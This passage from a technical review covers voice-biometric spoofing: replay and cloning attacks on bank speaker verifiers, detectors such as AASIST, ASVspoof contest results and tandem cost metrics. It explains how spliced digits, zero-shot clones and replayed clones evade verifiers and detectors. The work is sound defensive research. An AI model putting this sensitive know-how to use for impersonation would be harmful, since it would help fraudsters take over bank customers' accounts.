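| 2019, hidden real replays | – | – | 12.73% | 30.74% |
| 2021, real rooms | 6.48% | 45.44% | 38.07% | 24.25% |

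The rows don't form a trend, because the recordings differ and the 2017 entrants had real replays to train on. But an EER of 24.25% is far too high for a bank. With 10,000 genuine calls a day, a detector set to its equal-error threshold would block about 2,400 of them and miss nearly a quarter of the replays.

Some of the factors from 2019 mattered again. Detection was harder when the attacker had a better microphone or loudspeaker, or had recorded closer to the talker. It was easier when the genuine talker was closer to the verifier's microphone. Room size made no clear difference.

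The 2021 results are difficult to interpret because the "genuine" speech also came out of a loudspeaker, a high-quality studio model standing in for a human talker. Detectors had to distinguish speech played through one good loudspeaker from speech recorded in a room and then played through another. That may well be harder than recognizing a living person, and Liu and colleagues list recordings of human talkers among the improvements still to make.

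Two hidden sets of recordings gave some evidence of what the detectors were using. In one, the organisers had cut out the pauses, and the ten best entries did notably worse. Replay doesn't change the length of a pause, so the detectors must have been using the sound within it, such as noise and fading echo. These are legitimate signs of replay, unlike the exact zeros of 2017, although an attacker can remove pauses too.

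The other set contained new simulated replays, based on echoes and noise measured in the same rooms. The detectors did worse on these than on the real recordings, even though they had been trained on simulated data, and four of the top ten were almost useless. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulation lost some of the traces that real equipment leaves. A detector trained on one simulator can also fail on another, which suggests that the gap isn't simply between simulated and real sound.

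### Replay research since 2021

Few researchers used the 2021 replay data, as Liu and colleagues noted in their review of later work. One exception, *Audio compression-assisted feature extraction for voice replay attack detection* (2023), kept the contest's setup of training on the 2019 simulated data and testing on recordings from the 2021 rooms. The next edition, ASVspoof 5, has no physical access track, and no single contest seems to have replaced that track. Recent work is split among replays of cloned voices, older benchmarks and detectors that use several microphones.

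Detectors that use several microphones have the same difficulty. Neri and Virtanen trained theirs entirely on simulated replays and got EERs of roughly 8–14% on simulated test recordings, but 19–62% on real ones from ReMASC, which was recorded with microphone arrays. Random guessing would give an EER of about 50%. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) instead gives a very small network maps of the directions sound arrives from, and tests it in both familiar and new surroundings.

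The 2019 simulation is still in use. Shahriar describes the simulated data as recorded with real devices, and presents an EER of 5.09% on them as evidence of robustness to physical replay. The figure appears to come from the development set, which shares its replay conditions with the training set. It can't be compared with the contest results and, given what happened in 2019 and 2021, is weak evidence of performance in a real room.

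### Asking for new words

A bank can avoid much of this acoustic analysis by prompting for new words at every login. If the prompt is six random digits, there are a million possibilities, so a recording of one earlier login will almost never match.

An attacker with more recordings can cut them up, however. Kinnunen and colleagues warn that remixed recordings can match a prompt. With random digits this doesn't take much material. The expected number of digits an eavesdropper must hear before collecting all ten is

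10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3

or about five logins' worth. The early experiment in which false acceptances reached 89% used digits strung together in this way. Prompts made of whole sentences are harder to assemble, because the attacker needs many more words and because speakers blend neighbouring sounds, which makes crude joins audible.

A bank that prefers a fixed passphrase can keep fingerprints of past recordings and reject a call that matches one too closely, since nobody says a phrase exactly the same way twice. This check works against reused login recordings, even very clean ones, but it requires a growing database and can't detect a recording the attacker made elsewhere.

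New designs still use prompts. *ChaRVoC* (2026) generates a fresh sequence for each login to counter replay. It also provides a way to revoke a stolen voiceprint, and it doesn't require customers to register a phone. Using a fresh sequence is a sound defense if replay is the only attack considered.

Voice cloning undermines spoken prompts because the attacker no longer needs a recording of the requested words. Text-to-speech software can produce any sentence in the victim's voice, and voice conversion software can make the attacker sound like the victim while reading the prompt aloud. The words are correct, and the voiceprint may be close enough to be accepted. A short time limit for responding makes this harder, but it also makes login harder for slow or hesitant customers, and it gives less protection as cloning software gets faster. A prompt still forces the attacker to synthesize speech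 instead of playing a recording, and synthesis can leave its own traces in the audio.

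## Cloned voices and the detectors built to catch them

Cloning software can produce any sentence a bank prompts for, so its success against a verifier depends on how well it copies the voice. In text-to-speech software, a text encoder usually converts the words into features that describe pronunciation and rhythm, an acoustic decoder converts those features into a spectrogram, and a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform. Voice conversion starts from another person's speech instead of text, and its first network keeps the words but discards most of that person's voice.

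### Copying a voice

Few-shot systems start with a model of many speakers, and the attacker continues its training on recordings of the victim. Zero-shot systems need no further training. A speaker encoder computes a vector s from a few seconds of the victim's speech, and the decoder takes s as an extra input:

s = speaker encoder(victim's recording)

clone = vocoder(decoder(text encoder(words), s))

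The vector s is a voiceprint. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of 32 attacks that contributors built for the latest ASVspoof contest. Many of their speaker encoders are ECAPA-TDNNs, x-vector networks and other designs that researchers developed for verifiers. Zero-shot cloning therefore starts from roughly the same numbers that the verifier will compare. If the decoder works well, the clone's voiceprint points in nearly the same direction as the victim's. The match is seldom perfect, because the cloning software and the verifier usually use different networks and different recordings. The decoder can also lose part of what s encodes.

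MaryTTS, an older type of open-source system, builds new sentences from pieces of the victim's recordings instead of using a voiceprint. It cuts the recordings into segments, some as short as a diphone, which runs from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next. It then picks the segments that make up the new sentence with the least mismatch where they join. In effect, this automates the old trick of stringing recorded digits together. The speech within each segment is the victim's real voice, though the joins are often audible.

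### How verifiers score clones

Earlier ASVspoof databases of synthetic speech used about 100 speakers, mostly recorded in a studio. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers switched to audiobooks read by nearly 2,000 volunteers at home or in an office, on their own equipment. In one set-up, the contributors who built the attacks had up to three utterances of each victim's speech from the same session as the enrolment recording, as if they had eavesdropped on a login. In the others, they had about 30 seconds or about 20 minutes from different sessions, as if they had found the recordings online.

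Wang and colleagues then tested an ECAPA-TDNN verifier with no spoofing detector in front of it. The table shows its EER on nine cloning attacks in the evaluation set. The last column gives the EER of AASIST, a spoofing detector, on the same attacks.

| Impostor speech | Verifier's EER | AASIST detector's EER |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers in their own voices | 5.22% | – |
| A25, voice conversion | 9.96% | 21.01% |
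| A26, voice conversion | 15.77% | 31.35% |
| A24, voice conversion | 21.08% | 13.35% |
| A22, zero-shot text-to-speech | 27.52% | 17.63% |
| A21, zero-shot text-to-speech | 30.74% | 17.05% |
| A29, zero-shot text-to-speech (XTTS) | 31.88% | 8.93% |
| A28, zero-shot text-to-speech (YourTTS) | 38.44% | 32.10% |
| A17, zero-shot text-to-speech (ZMM-TTS) | 44.64% | 16.44% |
| A19, joined segments (MaryTTS) | 49.80% | 59.99% |

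The other seven evaluation attacks add adversarial filters, called Malafide and Malacopula, to cloned speech.

As with mimicry and replay, these EERs understate how many clones a verifier with a fixed threshold would accept. At the threshold where 5.22% of strangers pass, at least 44.64% of the A17 clones would pass, and probably many more.

A17's speaker encoder is an ECAPA-TDNN trained on VoxCeleb2, the same design and data as the verifier's, which may partly explain its success. But A24 also uses an ECAPA-TDNN encoder, and its EER is less than half of A17's. Voice conversion did worse than text-to-speech in this test, perhaps because some of the source speaker's voice remained.

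Some clones pose little threat. Three of the eight attacks in the contest's development set gave the verifier EERs between 1.47% and 2.13%, about the same as strangers did. But attackers can improve weak clones. The organisers let contributors submit speech to an online platform that scored it with a substitute verifier and three substitute detectors. One team saved several versions of its model during training and kept the one that gave the verifier the highest EER. Only a few contributors used the platform much, but some of their attacks became stronger over successive rounds.

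### Inside a spoofing detector

A verifier learns in training to ignore most signs of synthesis, along with the effects of loudspeakers and rooms. A detector for synthetic speech has to detect those signs of synthesis. Like a verifier, it has a front end that turns sound into features and a classifier that turns the features into a score.

A detector's front end may compute a spectrogram, as the constant-Q baseline for replay does, but then a designer has to decide in advance which details to keep. RawNet2 instead works on the waveform, starting with a bank of 20 filters that each pass one band of frequencies. Six blocks of convolutional layers then detect patterns in the filtered signals, a recurrent layer combines these patterns in time order, and the final layers produce the score. As a contest baseline, RawNet2 scored four seconds of audio at a time.

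AASIST uses an encoder like RawNet2's but a different classifier. Signs of synthesis may appear only at one moment, such as a badly formed consonant, or only in one frequency band, such as a buzz throughout the recording. AASIST represents moments as nodes in one graph and bands as nodes in another, and learns how much weight to give the connections between nodes. It then joins the graphs so it can detect a fault that appears only in one band at one moment. An extra node collects information from both graphs, and a maximum operation keeps the strongest evidence from parallel branches.

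The biggest recent change is in the front end, which can now be a pretrained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Developers hid parts of large amounts of unlabelled, genuine speech and trained these models to identify what was missing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge*, replaced AASIST's filters with the large version of wav2vec 2.0 and trained it together with the rest of AASIST to separate genuine speech from fakes. This version computes 1,024 numbers every 20 milliseconds and passes them through 24 transformer layers, which adjust each set of numbers using the rest of the recording. A plausible reason this works so well is that the model has already learned what a wide range of genuine speech looks like.

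Pretraining on general speech doesn't guarantee that a model can detect fakes. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* that audio language models performed close to chance when asked to check both the speaker and the authenticity of a recording. The models became competitive only after training for the task.

Chen and colleagues also altered their training recordings at random, a practice known as augmentation. They added noise, echo and distortion and passed the speech through various codecs, so that the detector couldn't treat clean sound as a sign of either class. To cover more kinds of synthesis, they made extra fakes with a text-to-speech model called VITS. Finally they combined 12 detectors, which came from training three designs on four different selections of data:

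final score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₂ × score₁₂

Averaging helps when the detectors make different mistakes. The team chose the weights by hand, based on each detector's results on the part of the evaluation set that the contest used for progress reports. The rules allowed this, but it probably made the combined detector look slightly better than it would on new speech.

### The ASVspoof 5 contest

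The contest drew 53 teams across two tracks, one for standalone detectors and one for verifiers protected against spoofing. The detector track's evaluation set contained 138,688 genuine and 542,086 spoofed utterances. None of its 16 attacks appeared in the training data. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the contest's training set, while the open condition allowed outside data and pretrained models as long as they didn't overlap with the evaluation set.

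The organisers had learned from the accidental cues in earlier databases. They found, for instance, that the loudest sample was at the same level in every file from two of the attacks, but not in genuine recordings. They rescaled every evaluation file, trimmed the silence at its ends by random amounts and cut it to a random length between four and ten seconds. They didn't change the training set, so a detector that had learned such shortcuts in training couldn't use them in the test.

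The main measure was a detection cost:

cost = 1.90 × P_miss + P_FA

Here P_miss is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects and P_FA the share of spoofed speech that it accepts. The weight of 1.90 comes from assuming that 5% of speech is spoofed and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting genuine speech, since (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.90. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The organisers ranked the entries by the lowest cost that any threshold could achieve, and also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed in advance. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), a first summary of the contest, gives both figures for every entry, including these:

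| Detector | Condition | EER | Lowest cost | Cost at preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 baseline | closed | 36.04% | 0.827 | 0.992 |
| AASIST baseline | closed | 29.12% | 0.711 | 0.930 |
| Team T32, ranked first | closed | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| Team T24, ranked third | closed | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Team T45, ranked first | open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Team T27, ranked third | open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

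T45 is the team of Chen and colleagues, whose closed-condition entry had an EER of 14.33%. Pretrained models seem to account for much of the difference between the open and closed conditions. The best open entry known not to have used a pretrained model, from team T47, had an EER of 9.18%, the same as the team's closed-condition entry.

### Old and new attacks

MaryTTS was the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition, with EERs of 59.99% and 63.75% for the two baselines. An EER above 50% means a detector tends to give fakes higher scores than genuine speech. The baselines did even worse on a simpler splicing attack in the development set, with EERs of almost 79%.

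The training set is the likely explanation. All eight of its attacks were neural text-to-speech systems that used versions of the same vocoder, HiFi-GAN, so detectors trained on them could do well by learning the vocoder's traces. MaryTTS has no neural vocoder and instead joins pieces of recorded human speech. Teams could see the problem in the development data, but the rules allowed them to use those data only for validation.

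MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect in the open condition, according to a second paper on the contest, *ASVspoof 5* by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026). Outside data may have helped, since the ASVspoof databases of 2015 and 2019 also contain MaryTTS speech. A model pretrained on natural speech may also be better at detecting neighbouring sounds that don't belong together.

The hardest attack to detect in the open condition was A28, a publicly available, pre-trained version of YourTTS. Among the better half of entries, the median minimum detection cost for A28 was 0.33. Wang and colleagues don't explain why it was so hard to detect. Sound quality may be one reason, since a program that predicts listeners' ratings of speech scored A28 slightly above the genuine recordings. A28's developers had also trained it on data beyond what the organisers gave contributors.

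Neither explanation is sufficient. XTTS, the other downloaded system from the same toolkit, also sounded about as good as genuine speech to the rating program, yet the AASIST baseline detected it fairly well. The YourTTS design is not always hard to detect either. AASIST had an EER of only 1.18% on a version in the development set that a contributor had trained from scratch, and that version also failed to fool the verifier. A detector's result on one copy of a cloning system may therefore be a poor guide to its result on a copy trained differently.

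### Codecs that resynthesize speech

The organisers passed much of the evaluation speech through codecs, some of it in simulated phone calls. Encodec was the most difficult codec for detectors. It is a neural codec that compresses speech with one network and rebuilds the waveform with another. The second network does much the same job as a vocoder and can leave similar traces, so a detector may classify genuine speech that has been through Encodec as synthetic.

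In the closed condition, the best entry's lowest cost on Encodec speech was 0.35 and the runner-up's was 0.55. Pretrained models helped here too, with the better half of open entries reaching a median of 0.26 on Encodec. Their median was below 0.2 for other types of codec. Narrow-band telephone codecs were the next hardest group.

Some participants asked what should count as spoofed speech if a genuine recording can carry the marks of a vocoder. Under the contest's definition, speech is spoofed if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it. The definition is clear, but it doesn't help a detector that relies on vocoder traces. Neural noise suppression can cause the same confusion, so a bank's detector might mistake a customer's voice for synthetic speech after they switch to a headset that uses it.

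### A threshold that accepts everything

The detector from Chen and colleagues ranked first in the open condition, but at the preset threshold it would have accepted every fake in the evaluation set. The organisers had chosen a threshold for log-likelihood ratios, which are positive when the evidence favours genuine speech and negative when it favours a fake. With the contest's costs, the right threshold is

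threshold = −log(1.90) ≈ −0.64

The team's detector gave scores between 0 and 1, like probabilities. Every such score is above the threshold of −0.64, so the detector accepted every recording. P_miss was therefore 0, P_FA was 1 and the cost was exactly 1. Three of the four best open entries had this problem.

It is easy to repair. If y is a probability that the speech is genuine, with both classes equally likely beforehand, then log(y / (1 − y)) is a log-likelihood ratio. On the original scale, the threshold of −0.64 then becomes

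1 / (1 + 1.90) ≈ 0.345

Wang and colleagues applied this conversion, and the detector's costs fell sharply over a range of thresholds. Team T27 had already calibrated its scores with logistic regression, and its cost at the preset threshold was much closer to its lowest possible cost.

The organisers had encouraged calibration but didn't require it or count it in the ranking, so the teams hadn't broken any rule. But a bank that installed such a detector with its default threshold would have no protection. The bank can choose a better threshold using its own genuine and fake recordings, as long as they resemble the calls it later receives.

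### The same detectors on other speech

To see how well the results carried over, the organisers invited the five leading open teams to run their detectors on older databases. All but the winner accepted. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake utterances.

| Test speech | EER range of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3–26.6% |
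| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild, celebrities and politicians online | 6.9–14.7% |

Most of the older fakes were made with technology that is now obsolete, so better cloning can't be the only reason the detectors failed. The genuine speech also changed, from home-made audiobooks to studio recordings or online video. Of these test sets, the 2021 logical access set is probably the closest to a bank's phone line, because its speech has passed through telephone channels. Two of the four detectors had equal error rates of 18.7% or more on it.

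Training on more databases helped somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained one wav2vec-based detector on different combinations of contest data and tested it on 14 collections. Its pooled EER was 15.20% when it was trained on ASVspoof 5 alone and 12.65% when the 2015 data were added. Adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.09%. On Codecfake, a collection of speech from neural codecs, no combination brought the EER below 21%.

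### Playing the clone through a loudspeaker

ASVspoof 5 treated clones as digital files. An attacker who holds a loudspeaker to a phone adds the distortions of a replay, and these can hide the signs of synthesis. With C for the clone and the other letters as in the replay equations, where L is the loudspeaker, R the room, M the verifier's microphone and N the noise,

replayed clone = C × L × R × M + N

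The terms for the attacker's original room, microphone and noise disappear because nobody recorded this sentence. A replay detector therefore has less to find than in an ordinary replay, though the cloning software may have copied some echo or noise from its sample of the victim. Detectors for synthetic speech also have difficulty, because many vocoder traces are faint and some lie at high frequencies, which loudspeakers reproduce unevenly. The room then adds echoes of earlier sounds, which blur fine detail.

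In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested how re-recording speech affects deepfake detectors. They built a dataset, ReplayDF, by re-recording genuine and synthetic speech in six languages using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Their best detector, which combined wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. Retraining it on speech with simulated playback, using echoes measured in the ReplayDF set-ups, lowered the second figure to about 11%. The test favoured the defence, because a bank can't measure an attacker's room and loudspeaker beforehand.

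The table shows the share of each type of speech that the detector classified correctly.

| Speech | Original files | Replayed | Replayed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Playback made synthetic speech pass as genuine and left genuine speech almost unaffected. Adding artificial noise to the original files changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points in either direction, so playback seems to hide the traces of synthesis by reshaping the sound rather than by adding noise. Worse recordings tended to be harder to classify, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 between quality and accuracy.

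Some detectors make the opposite error and label genuine speech as fake. In older training sets, the fakes often have worse audio quality than the genuine speech, so a detector can learn to treat poor audio as a sign of a fake. Müller and colleagues report that such detectors labelled both the genuine and the fake halves of ReplayDF as fake. A bank using such a detector would catch replayed clones but also turn away customers on bad phone lines.

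### Training on replayed clones

ReplayDF counts replayed human speech as genuine, which makes sense when the task is to judge whether a social media clip is synthetic. A bank, however, needs to reject a recording of its customer whether or not a computer produced the voice. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) counts both replayed human speech and cloned speech as attacks. Its dataset covers more than 13,000 speakers and 11 zero-shot text-to-speech systems, and has four classes: genuine speech, replayed genuine speech, clones and replayed clones. The open test set includes speakers, cloning systems, playback equipment and a room that don't appear in the training data.

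Detectors trained on the 2019 contest's synthetic speech had EERs of 43–46% on this open set, which is close to guessing. Training on EchoFake lowered a wav2vec-based detector's EER to 11.86% on the open set, compared with only 0.27% on familiar systems and equipment.

Most of the remaining errors did not involve clones. In the open test, the wav2vec detector rejected 99.7% of unreplayed clones and 97.1% of replayed ones, but only 67.6% of replayed human speech. RawNet2 rejected only 76.4% of replayed clones. With suitable training, a strong detector can still find signs of synthesis or playback in a replayed clone, but the older attack of playing a recording of a real person is harder to catch.

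He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, reported an EER of 3.05% on the EchoFake open set. Their detector asks two questions separately, whether a human or a machine produced the speech and whether a loudspeaker played it. Both branches start from a pretrained speech model followed by AASIST. The replay branch also receives constant-Q cepstral coefficients, the features of the ASVspoof replay baseline since 2017, through a gate:

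replay vector = vector from speech model + g × vector from constant-Q features

The network sets g, between 0 and 1, for each recording. Training also pulls together recordings that share a label. This is meant to keep human speech close to other human speech, whether or not it has been played through a loudspeaker, and replays close to other replays, regardless of who or what produced the voice.

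About half of the fall in EER from 11.86% to 3.05% came from a stronger starting point rather than the new design, since a plain four-class detector using the same pretrained model and AASIST had an EER of 7.26%. Without the old constant-Q features, the EER rose to 8.11%. Removing the rule that groups similar recordings lowered the EER slightly, to 2.70%, but made the detector worse at recognizing replayed human speech as a separate class.

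At an EER of 3.05%, the EchoFake-trained detector would still reject about 305 of 10,000 genuine callers, and this result doesn't carry over well to other recordings. He and colleagues also tested the detector on ReplayDF, using the F1 score for each class of recording. F1 combines the share of a class that a detector finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. The detector scored 40% for replayed clones and 38% for replayed human speech, while the best scores among competing detectors were 26% and 7%, respectively.

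He and colleagues also recorded about 185,000 replayed clones in Chinese, using 22 text-to-speech systems and 90 pairs of playback and recording devices. After training on a much larger collection, their detector recognized 97% of replayed clones from unfamiliar text-to-speech systems. It recognized 83% when the devices were unfamiliar and 74% when both were. These results suggest that unfamiliar equipment is a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar cloning software. The test contained no genuine speech, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

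## Scoring the verifier and the spoofing detector together

A bank that protects its verifier with a spoofing detector runs two models on every call but makes one decision. It should accept the customer and reject both zero-effort impostors and attackers using a spoof (replayed, cloned or otherwise manipulated speech).

Separate EERs for the verifier and the detector don't show how well they work together. The verifier's usual EER leaves out spoofs, and the detector's leaves out impostors, whose speech is bona fide and should pass the detector. The errors also interact. If the detector wrongly rejects a customer, even a perfect verifier can't let them in, and catching a clone that the verifier would have rejected anyway doesn't help the bank. *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that the detector that performs best on its own doesn't always protect a verifier best.

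### When both models must accept

The simplest rule is to accept a caller only if both models do. Suppose the verifier rejects a share m_v of customers and accepts a share i_v of impostors and s_v of spoofs. The detector rejects a share m_d of bona fide speech and accepts a share s_d of spoofs. If the two models make their errors independently within each type of caller, the error rates of the pair are

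P_miss = m_v + m_d − m_v × m_d

P_impostor = (1 − m_d) × i_v

P_spoof = s_v × s_d

P_spoof plays the same role as IAPAR in the testing standards.

Suppose a bank's verifier, on its own, rejects 2% of customers and accepts 2% of impostors and 60% of spoofs (invented figures). The bank raises the threshold slightly, and the rates become 3%, 1% and 50%. It then adds a detector that rejects 2% of bona fide speech and accepts 10% of spoofs. Together, the two reject 4.9% of customers and accept 1% of impostors and 5% of spoofs. Compared with the original verifier, the combined system accepts over 90% fewer spoofs but rejects more than twice as many customers.

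Kinnunen and colleagues consider the independence assumption reasonable because the two models detect different things. It is also convenient because different companies can build the verifier and the detector. But the assumption can fail when a test mixes strong and weak attacks. If every spoof that gets past the detector above also fools the verifier, the pair accepts 10% of spoofs, twice the calculated figure. Something similar can happen in practice. Among the nine cloning attacks without adversarial filters in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, MaryTTS produced the highest EERs for both the verifier and the AASIST detector.

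### Ways of joining the two models

A cascade runs the models in sequence. The order makes no difference if each model only accepts or rejects, but it matters if the second model supplies the final score. In *a-DCF*, Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) put the verifier RawNet3 first and the spoofing detector AASIST second. With a very low threshold on the verifier, the cascade's EER against impostors was 44.45%. Most impostors presumably passed the verifier, and AASIST can't distinguish one live speaker from another. Raising the verifier's threshold reduced the EER to 0.74%.

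Another option is to fuse the scores into one number and apply a single threshold, but the scores must be on similar scales. Jung, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *SASV 2022*, added the cosine similarity from an ECAPA-TDNN verifier to the score from AASIST. The EER was 19.31% against a mixture of impostors and spoofs, not much better than the verifier's 23.83% without a detector. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, but AASIST's raw scores have no limit, so they can dominate the sum. When they converted the AASIST scores to a range of 0 to 1, the EER fell to 1.71%.

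Adding scores has another weakness, which is that a very good match can outweigh evidence of a fake. Suppose a clone is 1,000 times as likely under the verifier's model of the customer as under its model of an impostor, but the detector finds it 100 times as likely to be a spoof as to be live speech. The likelihood ratios are L_v = 1,000 and L_d = 0.01. Adding their logarithms amounts to multiplying the ratios, which gives 10, in favour of acceptance. A better rule compares the customer with a mixture of the two alternatives:

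combined ratio = 1 / ((1 − ρ) / L_v + ρ / L_d)

Here ρ is the assumed share of spoofs among the attempts that should fail. With ρ = 0.84, the combined ratio is about 0.012, which strongly favours rejection. The combined ratio is low if either ratio is low, much as it would be if the bank took the smaller of the two scores.

Teams in ASVspoof 5 tried several rules of this type. One rule took the minimum of the two scores, and another multiplied the verifier's score by the detector's score raised to the power of 1,000. For a detector score between 0 and 1, the second rule is almost a hard gate, since 0.999 raised to that power is about 0.37 and 0.99 raised to that power is about 0.00004.

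Embedding fusion combines the models before they produce scores. Jung and colleagues fed the enrolled voiceprint, the new voiceprint and AASIST's 160-number summary of the new recording into a small neural network. Its EER was 6.54%, worse than the result from adding properly scaled scores. The network had only 20 speakers to learn from, because the large VoxCeleb2 collection contains no spoofs.

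A single network can also both verify the speaker and detect spoofing, but its training data must contain many speakers and many fakes. One such network, a baseline in ASVspoof 5, was trained first on speaker recognition, then on real recordings passed through vocoders, and finally on the contest's own data. The vocoded recordings provide fakes of far more speakers than most spoofing datasets contain.

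### The tandem cost and the pooled error rate

The early ASVspoof contests ranked spoofing detectors by their EER alone. Shim and colleagues explain that this let researchers without experience in speaker verification take part, at a time when nobody knew the best way to combine a detector with a verifier.

In 2018 researchers proposed the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, which adds spoofs to the detection cost that NIST uses for verifiers:

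t-DCF = C_miss × π_customer × P_miss + C_impostor × π_impostor × P_impostor + C_spoof × π_spoof × P_spoof

Each C is the cost of one type of error, and each π is the assumed share of one type of caller. The formula reduces to the NIST cost when π_spoof is zero (*t-DCF*, 2018).

For the contests from 2019 onwards, the organisers fixed the verifier and its threshold, so entrants could improve only the detector. With the error rates of the pair inserted, the formula becomes

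t-DCF = C₀ + C₁ × m_d + C₂ × s_d

where C₂ = C_spoof × π_spoof × s_v

C₀ is the cost of the verifier's errors when there are no spoofs, and C₁ is the cost of rejecting bona fide speech. C₂ includes s_v, the share of spoofs that fool the verifier, so a detector gets little credit for stopping weak clones and a lot for stopping convincing ones. A standalone EER can't reflect this difference.

The t-DCF requires separate scores from a verifier and a detector, so it cannot evaluate a single network with one output. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) multiplies the error rates of the two models, assuming that their decisions are independent.

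For the first spoofing-aware speaker verification challenge, SASV 2022, Jung and colleagues used a measure that needs only one score. The SASV-EER treats customers as one class and puts impostors and spoofs together in the other. This made all designs comparable, but the result depends on how many spoofs the test contains. Suppose that, at some threshold, a verifier accepts 1% of impostors and 40% of spoofs. If spoofs make up 65% of the attempts that should fail, roughly the share in the 2022 challenge, then

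pooled false acceptance rate = 0.35 × 1% + 0.65 × 40% ≈ 26%

With a share of 10%, it would be 4.9%, making the same verifier look five times safer. Shim and colleagues strongly discourage further use of the SASV-EER.

### The tandem EER

Kinnunen and colleagues wanted a single error rate that didn't depend on assumed costs or on the mix of attempts in the test. A single model normally has one threshold at which the miss and false-acceptance rates are equal. A verifier and a detector each have their own threshold, so many pairs of settings can make the two rates equal. For example, a strict verifier with a lenient detector might do this, as might a lenient verifier with a strict detector.

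The pairs of thresholds form a path, and changing the share of spoofs in the test shifts the path. Kinnunen and colleagues proved that all the paths cross at one point, where

P_miss = P_impostor = P_spoof

The common value is the concurrent t-EER. It doesn't depend on the share of spoofs because both types of false acceptance have the same rate, so their combined rate is the same in any proportion.

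The t-EER can be higher than either model's ordinary EER. In one simulation, Kinnunen and colleagues gave the verifier an EER of 8% against impostors and 35% against spoofs, and the detector an EER of 10%. For independent, bell-shaped score distributions with equal spread, the pair's three error rates are equal at about 11%. However, the measure requires two separate scores, and it counts rejecting a customer as equally bad as admitting a fraudster.

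### The architecture-agnostic cost

Shim and colleagues kept the three terms of the t-DCF but measured the error rates on the system's final decision. Their architecture-agnostic detection cost function, or a-DCF, therefore needs one score and works with any design. It also doesn't need the independence assumption. Dividing the cost by that of accepting everybody gives the form used in ASVspoof 5:

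a-DCF = α × P_miss + (1 − γ) × P_impostor + γ × P_spoof

The organisers assumed that 94.05% of attempts come from the customer, 0.95% from impostors and 5% from spoofs. They set the cost of a miss at 1 and that of either false acceptance at 10, as Wang and colleagues report. So

α = 0.9405 / (10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05) ≈ 1.58

γ = (10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84

Accepting everyone costs 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, and rejecting everyone costs 1.58. For the bank in the earlier example, with rounded error rates, the costs are

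verifier alone: 1.58 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.02 + 0.84 × 0.60 ≈ 0.54

with detector: 1.58 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.01 + 0.84 × 0.05 ≈ 0.12

The detector is clearly worth having under these assumptions. If only 0.1% of attempts are spoofs and the share of impostors stays the same, α rises to about 9.4 and γ falls to about 0.1. The cost is then 0.26 for the verifier alone and 0.49 with the detector, because the extra rejected customers now matter more than the spoofs. The two costs are equal when about one attempt in 190 is a spoof. A bank with fewer spoofs could still keep the detector and lower its threshold so that it rejects only the most obvious fakes.

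The same reversal occurs with real systems. Shim and colleagues compared two single networks, one better at rejecting spoofs and the other at rejecting impostors. When spoofs made up 5% of attempts, the first network's lowest cost was 0.022 and the second's was 0.027. When spoofs made up 1%, the second network became the better choice, with a lowest cost of 0.042 against 0.058.

The formula uses only the product of a spoof's probability and its cost, so a bank that expects spoofs to be 50 times rarer than the contest assumed, but 50 times more costly, gives them the same weight as the contest did.

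Developers can also build these choices into training. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) uses a smooth version of the cost because ordinary error counts jump when a score crosses the threshold and give a network no gradient.

### The 2022 challenge

SASV 2022 used synthetic and converted speech from the 2019 ASVspoof contest. The ECAPA-TDNN verifier had an EER of 1.63% against impostors, but its SASV-EER was 23.83%. Eight of the 23 teams got an SASV-EER below 1%, and the winner reached 0.13%. The three best entries combined several verifiers and detectors. One fused scores, one fused decisions and one fused embeddings, so the method of fusion probably wasn't decisive.

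Jung and colleagues' hope that the results would ease concerns about spoofing now looks premature, because the test's genuine speech came from a small studio collection and its fakes predate current cloning software.

### The ASVspoof 5 verification track

ASVspoof 5 was much harder. Its verification track used about 101,000 genuine and 396,000 spoofed utterances, some of them passed through telephone-type codecs. Like the detector track, it had a closed and an open condition. The table gives the lowest costs achievable at any threshold.

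| System | Condition | a-DCF | t-DCF | t-EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' verifier, no detector | – | 0.687 | – | – |
| Baseline with fused scores | closed | 0.681 | 0.930 | 28.78% |
| Baseline with one network | closed | 0.574 | – | – |
| Team T47 | closed | 0.317 | 0.526 | 7.49% |
| Team T24 | closed | 0.295 | 0.618 | 9.58% |
| Team T45 | closed | 0.281 | – | – |
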